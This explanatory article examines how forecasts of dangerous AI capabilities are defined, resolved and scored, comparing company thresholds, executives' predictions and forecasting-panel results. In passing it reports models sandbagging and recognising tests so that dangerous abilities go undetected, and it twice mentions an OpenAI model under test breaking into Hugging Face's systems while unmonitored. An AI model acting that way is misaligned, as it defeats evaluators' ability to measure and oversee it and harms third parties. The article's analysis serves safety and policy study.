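# Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities: how they are judged and how fast the gaps have closed

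## What is being forecast and how a forecast is judged

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are predictions of when AI systems will be able to do things that could cause or enable mass harm. Most often, the predictions are about AI systems helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, copying themselves to new machines, directing weapons without a human operator, or speeding up AI research enough that the other abilities arrive sooner. Researchers, company executives, governments and professional forecasters have made such predictions for years, and some of their dates have now passed.

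Companies plan around forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, and nine of those policies name abilities that would call for stronger protection. If an ability is two years away, everyone has two years to prepare for it. But checking a forecast afterwards requires knowing exactly what it predicted, and most public claims are too vague.

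### Ability, tendency and risk

The claims "AI can help make a virus", "AI will help make a virus" and "AI will get people killed" need quite different evidence, but they are often treated as the same claim.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is something the model tends to do. A model can have a capability without a propensity to use it. For example, it may be able to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon and still refuse. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion. Tests record only performance, so a model that refuses a question or fails a task may still have the competence.

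A forecaster also cannot infer propensity from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do if given dangerous tools and put under pressure, and found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from safe behaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous when the person it obeys is malicious.

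*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, treats risk as the severity of a potential harm together with its likelihood. That likelihood depends on much besides the model's capabilities. CSIS notes that AI may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges, or write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts it.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause or enable mass harm, whether or not the system tends to do it. CSIS would narrow this definition so that even an impressive skill counts as dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle on a particular actor's credible path to harm. Specifying the actor is useful because a state laboratory and a lone amateur face different obstacles, so the same model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

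### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that should trigger stronger safeguards once a model has it. Developers make if-then promises based on these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company must protect the model better, restrict its use, or stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyberattack capability. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets. The "Critical" level, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates, includes finding unknown flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and turning them into working attacks, without step-by-step human direction.

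Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for AI research at models that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or at a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. METR quotes the coding start-up Magic, whose threshold for self-replication is a model that could support itself through cybercrime and spend the proceeds on any number of copies of itself. OpenAI lists self-replication only as a "research category" because it believes nobody has yet worked out the threat well enough to measure it rigorously.

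Biology has the most wordings to compare.

| Developer and level | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, existing weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with catastrophic potential | Not stated |
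| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy an agent that would otherwise take one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Amazon, quoted by METR | Someone who is not a subject expert | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Google DeepMind, quoted by METR | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

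Some of these differences come from measuring different things. OpenAI's framework lists an ability and the resulting risk in separate columns. Google DeepMind combines the two, so anyone applying its threshold has to estimate harm as well as ability. xAI requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That threshold measures refusal, so a model could become far more knowledgeable without ever crossing it.

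Some of the vagueness is deliberate. In its framework, as quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as giving "important flexibility" while the understanding of risk is still developing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) shows the drawback of that flexibility. It scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

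Companies also change the wording of their thresholds. In the 2025 version that METR quotes, Anthropic's first AI research threshold was full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work, a much lower bar than replacing the whole staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, because it no longer fits the systems the company builds. A prediction that a company's threshold will be crossed by 2027 therefore means little unless it specifies which version of the threshold it uses.

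### Turning a claim into a forecast

The claim "AI will soon help make bioweapons" is too vague to be shown wrong. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to specify details such as the deadline and what counts as help.

The AI's help could go to an amateur, a biology graduate or a state programme. Suppose the claim is about novices, meaning people with no laboratory expertise.

In a forecast of when a model could help someone make a weapon, "help" might mean answering questions, writing a plan, or coaching someone through physical lab work. The weapon might be a known agent or a new one, and "make" might or might not include releasing it. Each choice of definition changes the expected date, possibly by years.

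Novices could already read books, so the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise use. Whether a model reaches the threshold therefore depends on the baseline. If the baseline is fixed, for example at the tools of 2021, every later advance in AI counts towards the threshold. A baseline of "existing tools" rises as good models spread, because it comes to include last year's free chatbot. Each new model could then add only a little, and the threshold might never be reached even while the absolute danger grew.

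A forecast's deadline could apply to a model's release, to the experiment, or to publication of the result. These dates can be far apart. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, complained that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by a rule fixed in advance, whether the event happened. The easiest rule is to wait for a developer to announce that its model has crossed a threshold, but that partly measures the developer's caution. Anthropic has switched on safeguards as a precaution while still unsure whether its models had passed the relevant threshold, so switching on safeguards does not show that a model has the ability.

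*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the kinds of evidence in common use that an outside judge would need. Testers can check whether a new model scores below an older one already judged safe. They can test for the specific skill whose absence experts think is holding attackers back. Or they can have people work through a harmless simulation of the threat, some with the model and some without, and compare success rates. This last method is the most direct, but it is slow.

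Now suppose two people write down rules for the claim, both about novices, both with a deadline of 1 December 2026.

- Rule A says yes if, in a controlled study, access to a leading model at least doubles novices' odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with the internet alone.
- Rule B says yes if a laboratory trial, chosen in advance, finds that access to AI significantly raises the rate at which participants complete a multistage task with their own hands.

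Both rules are fair readings of "help make". CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, so the forecast resolves yes under Rule A. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, in which AI had no significant effect on completion, so the forecast resolves no under Rule B.

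Rule B is closer to the harm that people worry about, and most readers would probably choose it over Rule A. But it is biased toward "no", because "no significant effect" can mean either that AI does not help or that the trial was too small to detect the help it gives, and Rule B counts both as "no". Rule A is biased toward "yes", because it gives full credit for a document that its author may be unable to carry out. Someone who made the original claim in 2024 can cite the first study and someone who dismissed it can cite the second, so neither has to change their mind.

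### Three distances

The difference between the two studies is a test-to-use gap, the gap between doing well on a test and achieving the same thing in the world. This gap also appears outside biology, including in AI agents (models that take actions through software tools). *Singapore Consensus 2026* describes consistent gaps between what agents appear able to do on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions for comparing models, and what they do reliably on real tasks.

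The capability gap is the distance between the best current system and a stated threshold or human standard, measured in whatever unit the test reports, such as percentage points below an expert's score. This gap can close completely while the test-to-use gap stays wide. That combination explains many of the arguments in which one side says the danger has arrived and the other says nothing has happened.

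Lag is the time between a leading closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, while anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. *Singapore Consensus 2026* notes that open-weight models currently lack effective safeguards against misuse. Somebody can probably get these models to do whatever they are capable of, so the distinction between capability and propensity matters less for them.

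### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster stated, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. The score for a set of questions is the average, so a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

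Forecasters are also judged on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely happen, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can be calibrated but not very useful if they only repeat the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. A sensible forecast still starts from the base rate, which can be hard to choose for dangerous capabilities. There is plenty of precedent for predicting whether AI will master a new benchmark, since new benchmarks regularly reach saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. But to predict a mass-casualty attack carried out with AI's help, forecasters have to use the base rate for a broader category, such as all biological attacks or all attacks by small groups. People who choose different categories will disagree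 widely before they have discussed AI at all.

One surprising outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. If ten unrelated events each have a true chance of 10% and one of them happens, a forecaster who said 10% each time gets an average score of 0.09, and a rival who said 50% each time gets 0.25, where lower is better. But on the one event that happened, the rival scores 0.25 and the first forecaster 0.81, so anyone who looked only at that event would choose the worse forecaster.

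Forecasts about AI are harder to judge because the questions are usually related. The release of one strong model can settle a dozen questions about coding, biology and hacking in the same week. If a panel got all twelve wrong, its score may be counting the same mistake twelve times.

### Tests as early warning

Forecasters and developers both rely heavily on tests of current models. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify two assumptions behind this reliance. The first is that a model that does not show an ability in testing probably cannot use it to do harm. The second is that weaker forms of a dangerous ability will appear before the dangerous form.

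The problem with the first premise is that a test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a model may fail just because the testers did not get the best out of it. The effort to get a model's best performance, through better tools, prompts and computing, is called elicitation, and it can change the result greatly. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on a security benchmark. After another team built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

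Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do so only on tests, a model has to recognise that it is being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use, and concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The premise has a partial defence. Where the worry is human misuse, testers need to find only what attackers could find, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, though they think current testing falls well short of it. The advantage also more or less disappears once a model's weights are public. The defence fails for a model acting on its own initiative, which might use abilities that no tester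 thought to look for. Something like this happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

On the second premise, Barnett and Thiergart argue that nothing guarantees the weaker ability will appear before the dangerous one. The step between them may be so short that it falls between two rounds of testing, or a single advance may produce both at once. The GPT-4 Turbo result makes this more plausible, since a jump from 5% to 71% required no new model.

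Biology fits the premise better, because the weaker ability did appear first. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. It cannot argue strongly that the risk is high either, and calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The test results did not show how far the models still were from the dangerous ability.

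## What AI companies predicted and what they later declared

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in using biology to cause harm, but "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He extrapolated that the systems he expected in two to three years would carry "a substantial risk" of filling in all the missing pieces "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in ...".

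Two to three years from that date is July 2025 to July 2026, so the forecast is now due, but it is hard to score because "substantial risk" doesn't specify a probability. If Amodei meant 25%, his Brier score would be 0.06 if the outcome was "no" and 0.56 if it was "yes". If he meant 60%, the scores would be 0.36 and 0.16.

The condition about guardrails also makes the prediction harder to judge. Amodei included it in his written prediction but left it out of his spoken remarks, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. Companies did add guardrails, so a literal reader could say that the written prediction never applied. It can still be checked, because developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the safeguards, and run many of their weapons tests on those.

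The extrapolation rested on three growth rates. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives an increase of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between 30 and 8,000 times over the whole period. Amodei did not convert this increase into steps of weapon production in his testimony.

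Anthropic, the forecaster's own company, could not resolve his forecast on time. When the deadline arrived, its newest top model was Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to make such weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, provides some evidence against the strong reading. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors in the model's output, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. The ability to notice a wrong number is one of the pieces an amateur is missing, so "all the missing pieces" looks premature even two months after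 the deadline.

### The self-replication remark

Amodei made his other much-repeated prediction in an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. It concerned Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale of safeguards that the company modelled on the biosafety levels for handling viruses. According to a blog's copy of the interview, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei guessed that ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year" and that ASL-4 could happen "anywhere from 2025 to 2028".

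He described ASL-3 as a substantial increase in the risk of biological misuse compared with using Google, and suggested 20% as a rough figure. ASL-4 covered models that would let a state greatly increase its military capabilities, and models that were, by various measures, "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild".

That last phrase soon appeared without its context. This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able* repeats a headline from the site Futurism that models could do all this "by next year". The headline gives only the first year of Amodei's four-year range and omits his words "pretty close to", so checking it at the end of 2025 would not test his prediction.

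His actual dates have held up so far. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections in May 2025, well inside the window he gave, and his window for ASL-4 runs until the end of 2028. However, switching on protections is not the same as a model substantially increasing the risk, which is not on record.

### What the sceptics said

Sceptics' claims from the same period are harder to prove wrong because they had no deadlines. Twelve days before Amodei's testimony, Pringle (2023) reported in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* that Gates thought the outlook was "not as grim as some people think". In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that debate about existential risk was very premature until somebody had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning.

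Neither claim can be judged true or false under the rule applied to Amodei. Gates did not name an event, and LeCun gave a condition instead of a date and did not say how to test whether a system learns as well as a cat.

A more generous reading is that both men gave low odds that AI would become seriously dangerous within about three years. Whether they were right then depends on what counts as seriously dangerous. If the test is whether a leading developer has turned on special safeguards against bioweapons, they were proved wrong in May 2025. They have not yet been proved wrong if the test is a laboratory trial showing that AI significantly helps novices, because the trial that CSIS reports found no significant help.

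LeCun's condition may also have been the wrong one. It assumes that AI won't be dangerous until it can learn as generally as an animal does. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, when it was still unsettled whether AI could learn like a cat. However, LeCun was talking about human extinction, and one break-in is weak evidence about that.

Amodei conceded to Klein in 2024 that models helped only slightly more than a Google search, and that he had no "direct hard evidence" that the many people who dismissed the biological risk were wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

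### What the companies declared

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic put under ASL-3. The protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of weapons-related material, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. When it announced the protections, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started building them while its best model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them.

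Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made two remarks in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that, read separately, give quite different impressions of what the company had found. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, only that it was close enough that the company could not rule it out. He also said that, according to the company's modelling, synthesising something like COVID "might be possible". *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the same day, quotes the second remark.

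OpenAI's forecast and later declaration were similar. Early in 2025 it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon. In July it began treating ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

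Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each critical capability level, so that it has warning when a later model may soon reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that August. This arrangement is better for scoring forecasts because it distinguishes models that are close to a critical level from models that have reached it.

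In the summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1, its term for the ability to help non-specialists make existing weapons. Thirteen pages later, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes that threshold, and explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. After the biology tests, it concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold. If a forecasting question had asked whether Anthropic would declare by October 2026 that one of its models had CB-1, one judge could have resolved it "yes" from the summary and another "no" from the body of the same document.

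The company is firmer about its higher thresholds. It found that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the level for new weapons, because the model has few novel ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and often makes mistakes that take an expert to spot. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI research that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November successor, which is again one underlying model, sold to everyone as Fable with strong biology and cyber safeguards, and available as Mythos to organisations that apply for access.

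### Why "cannot rule out" arrives early

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 for the second reason. Such a precautionary label means that tests did not show the model was far enough below the threshold, which can happen well before a model has the ability in question.

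The head start equals the tests' margin of error divided by the speed of progress. Suppose that models become dangerous at 80 on some scale of ability, that tests can be wrong by 20 points either way, and that models improve by 20 points a year. The developer can rule out danger only while its model scores below 60, so it applies the label at 60, a year before its models become dangerous. If the tests could be wrong by 40 points, it would apply the label at 40, two years early.

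So a forecast that resolves on the label resolves early, and how early has little to do with AI. Better tests would make the label come later even if the models didn't change. Poor elicitation can lower a model's measured score so much that the label comes late.

None of this makes the precaution a mistake. Protections for the public should be in place before the danger arrives, and Anthropic wrote that acting early let it refine them before it needed them. But counting the ASL-3 label as a correct prediction gives Amodei's forecast too much credit. He predicted a substantial increase in risk, whereas in 2025 the company only stopped being confident that there was no such increase.

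The label also weakens the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic promised to keep testing Opus 4, and said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Sixteen months later, with much stronger models, it still could not say with full confidence whether they had crossed it. The September card explains that the company may spend less time on this question when the safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of a safety team's time, but it can leave the forecast unresolved indefinitely.

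### The same firm predicts, tests and decides

Amodei predicted when AI models would reach ASL-3, and his company, Anthropic, defined that level, ran most of the tests and announced the result. OpenAI also predicted that its models would soon reach its "High" capability level, and a few months later it decided to treat one of them as having reached it.

Some critics think the companies exaggerate the dangers of AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. On this view, the companies' warnings promote their products and support the case for rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow.

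Companies have an equally plausible motive to play danger down. Klein pressed Amodei on whether any company would really stop under investor pressure once so much money depended on its models. Amodei answered that Klein was right to be sceptical.

One reply to the charge of exaggeration is that the labels have drawbacks for the companies that apply them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. A company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to accept such blocks in the first place. But the loosening also shows how strong the pressure to relax safeguards can be.

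Amodei's requests to Congress also support his defenders' case, but less than they seem to, because Ng's complaint was that big companies would welcome regulation. Amodei asked for compulsory testing of new models, named the US standards agency NIST as a suitable overseer, and accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

Outside testing is a better answer, but a limited one. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's assessment that the risk from automated research is low, but Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 decision, points out how much that decision depends on human-intensive evaluations. These are harder for outsiders to repeat than automated tests, which need only the questions and the model, because a panel of weapons specialists is hard to reassemble.

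The conflict of interest matters most where a finding saves the company trouble. "Below CB-2" is convenient for Anthropic, but the company restricted Mythos 5.1's access to sensitive biology research anyway, so it gained less from the result than it could have. The finding on automated research deserves more suspicion, because a "yes" would raise awkward questions about whether the company should continue at its present speed. It is also the finding that has drawn open disagreement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses it under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

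### Yardsticks that moved

A forecast tied to a company's threshold can also become impossible to resolve if the company removes the threshold. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion. It said it would address the risk through its usage rules, for example by restricting political campaigning, and reserve the framework for severe harms that met stricter criteria. That left no one to resolve a prediction that an OpenAI model would reach "High" in persuasion by 2026.

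Amodei had told Klein that ASL-4 would probably cover persuasion, and Anthropic still has a threshold for harmful manipulation. In September 2026, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for that threshold's second tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a separate threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities, which called for more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. By September 2026 the system card listed two threats under autonomy: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. Neither depends on whether a model can copy itself and survive. OpenAI's autonomy category had also covered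 survival and replication, but its 2025 framework demoted replication to a subject for research.

These changes have a reasonable justification. A model that copies itself has not yet hurt anyone, and a model that can do a research team's work is probably more dangerous and easier to test for. But companies rewrite their thresholds as models approach them. That is when they learn most about the old wording's flaws and also when keeping that wording would start to cost them money, so outsiders can hardly tell which reason explains a change.

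*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling* accuses the company of retreating from a different promise without saying so. In its first policy, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The missing definition also affects Amodei's 2024 forecast. He admitted to Klein that Anthropic had not fully specified ASL-4, and the company has since dropped the self-replication half of his description from its thresholds. His forecast window runs to 2028, but Anthropic may never announce the event he predicted.

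### Gates's claim that the thresholds have passed

Bill Gates became more worried about AI during 2026. His annual letter in January still presented misuse by bad actors as a risk to guard against (Fortune, 2026). In August he told interviewers that AI had already crossed critical thresholds (Tech Brew). He also complained that the industry had ignored milestones it once said would warrant more caution, such as AI making recipes for bioweapons (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *The most dangerous thing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling Klein on 29 September that AI had crossed both the cyber threshold and the "bio threshold" early in the year.

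Gates did not say whose thresholds he meant, so his claim can only be judged by the reasons he gave. On biology, he said that only nation states used to be able to design a new pathogen, and that small groups can now do it with the latest AI tools. The nearest published threshold is Anthropic's CB-2, and the company found in September that its model did not cross it. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biology gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert in these exercises has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

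The best published support for Gates is probably an exercise in the same system card. Teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. This suggests AI can stand in for some scarce expertise, but there were only five biologists, the task was defensive, and the graders judged plans on paper. When Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a harmful agent with the model's help, raters found the results only marginally feasible.

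If Gates meant the lower threshold, help for amateurs with known weapons, the evidence is somewhat better but the date is wrong. Anthropic began taking precautions against that risk in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, because they could not rule it out. Neither company has published a result from early 2026 that confirms it. Supporting his date would require a study, using a model from that period, in which small groups did markedly better with AI than without it on work that specialists then checked in a laboratory.

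The cyber half of the claim is stronger. Gates pointed to models that find security flaws in code that people had been checking for more than 20 years, and named the releases leading up to Mythos. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". But OpenAI's "Critical" level requires working attacks on strongly defended systems as well as finding flaws. The September card reports several tests of building such attacks, and Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber tests. These scores compare the models with each other and do not show how either would do against a well-defended company. The Hugging Face break-in is closer to what Gates described, but it happened in July, so it is better evidence that AI had become dangerous in this way by the summer than that it had done so "early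 this year".

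## Forecasting panels whose answers have come due

A forecasting panel is a group of people who answer the same questions about the future, under resolution rules that the organisers fix in advance. Panels avoid some problems with company predictions, because the questions have deadlines and the forecasters usually do not judge their own answers. Since 2022, four panels have forecast AI abilities that could contribute to mass harm, and some of their questions have now come due.

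### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students, as Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

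Participants forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams and tried to persuade one another. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about threats to humanity, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

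The organisers hoped short-run questions would help show which side to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* lists the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
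|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters more than the experts. When the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

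Over all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' advantage on AI disappeared partly because they did worse on other topics. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Perhaps people who work on a technology expect more of it, though two fields are too few to tell.

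Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change works well for such questions, but it would have failed for the Olympiad, since no AI system had a gold medal in 2022.

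Some of the resolved questions concerned biological weapons, but the institute's summary gives no separate score for them. Three years without such an attack would favour the superforecasters over the biorisk experts only slightly. According to Williams, the experts' medians added up to 3.4 biological attacks killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the superforecasters' to 2. If such attacks were equally likely in every year, the chance of three years passing without one would be about 69% on the experts' numbers and 81% on the superforecasters'. The participants also could not agree on a base rate for these questions, because some wanted to count attempted attacks and others only successful ones.

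The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on short-run questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so the short-run results did not settle the argument about long-run danger.

### Matching a team of virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's later biology study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, had a smaller and more specialised panel. It consisted of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters whom the institute chose for their results in geopolitical tournaments. The panel forecast when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about fixing problems with laboratory experiments. The experts thought this ability would raise the yearly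 risk of a human-caused epidemic several times over.

Most participants expected AI to outperform the best team of virologists only after 2030. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a group of top virologists, so most of the panel was wrong by more than five years. The question was about outperforming the best team rather than matching it, but a forecast of 2031 would be too late even on that strict reading. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another ability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

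Models reached these levels within months of the survey, so part of the participants' error was underestimating what AI could nearly do already. A virologist who last tried a chatbot a year earlier could easily make this mistake, and so could a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections. It is easier to fix than a poor sense of where AI is heading, because an organiser can run the test first and tell everyone the current score.

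*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the institute's forecasters overestimated how many novices using AI would succeed in a laboratory trial. The virology result therefore does not show that panels underestimate AI's help with biology in general. Underestimating the test-to-use gap would explain why forecasters were too cautious about a written test but too confident about laboratory work.

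### A one-year survey

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, gave its forecasters the current scores when it asked them what would happen by the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

Most of the forecasters had come through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, describes them as fairly junior people with short timelines. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If even this group underestimated AI in some area, most other people probably did too.

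| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

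The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Its largest miss was on Cybench, the only test of hacking, where models gained 47 points and the median respondent had expected 27.

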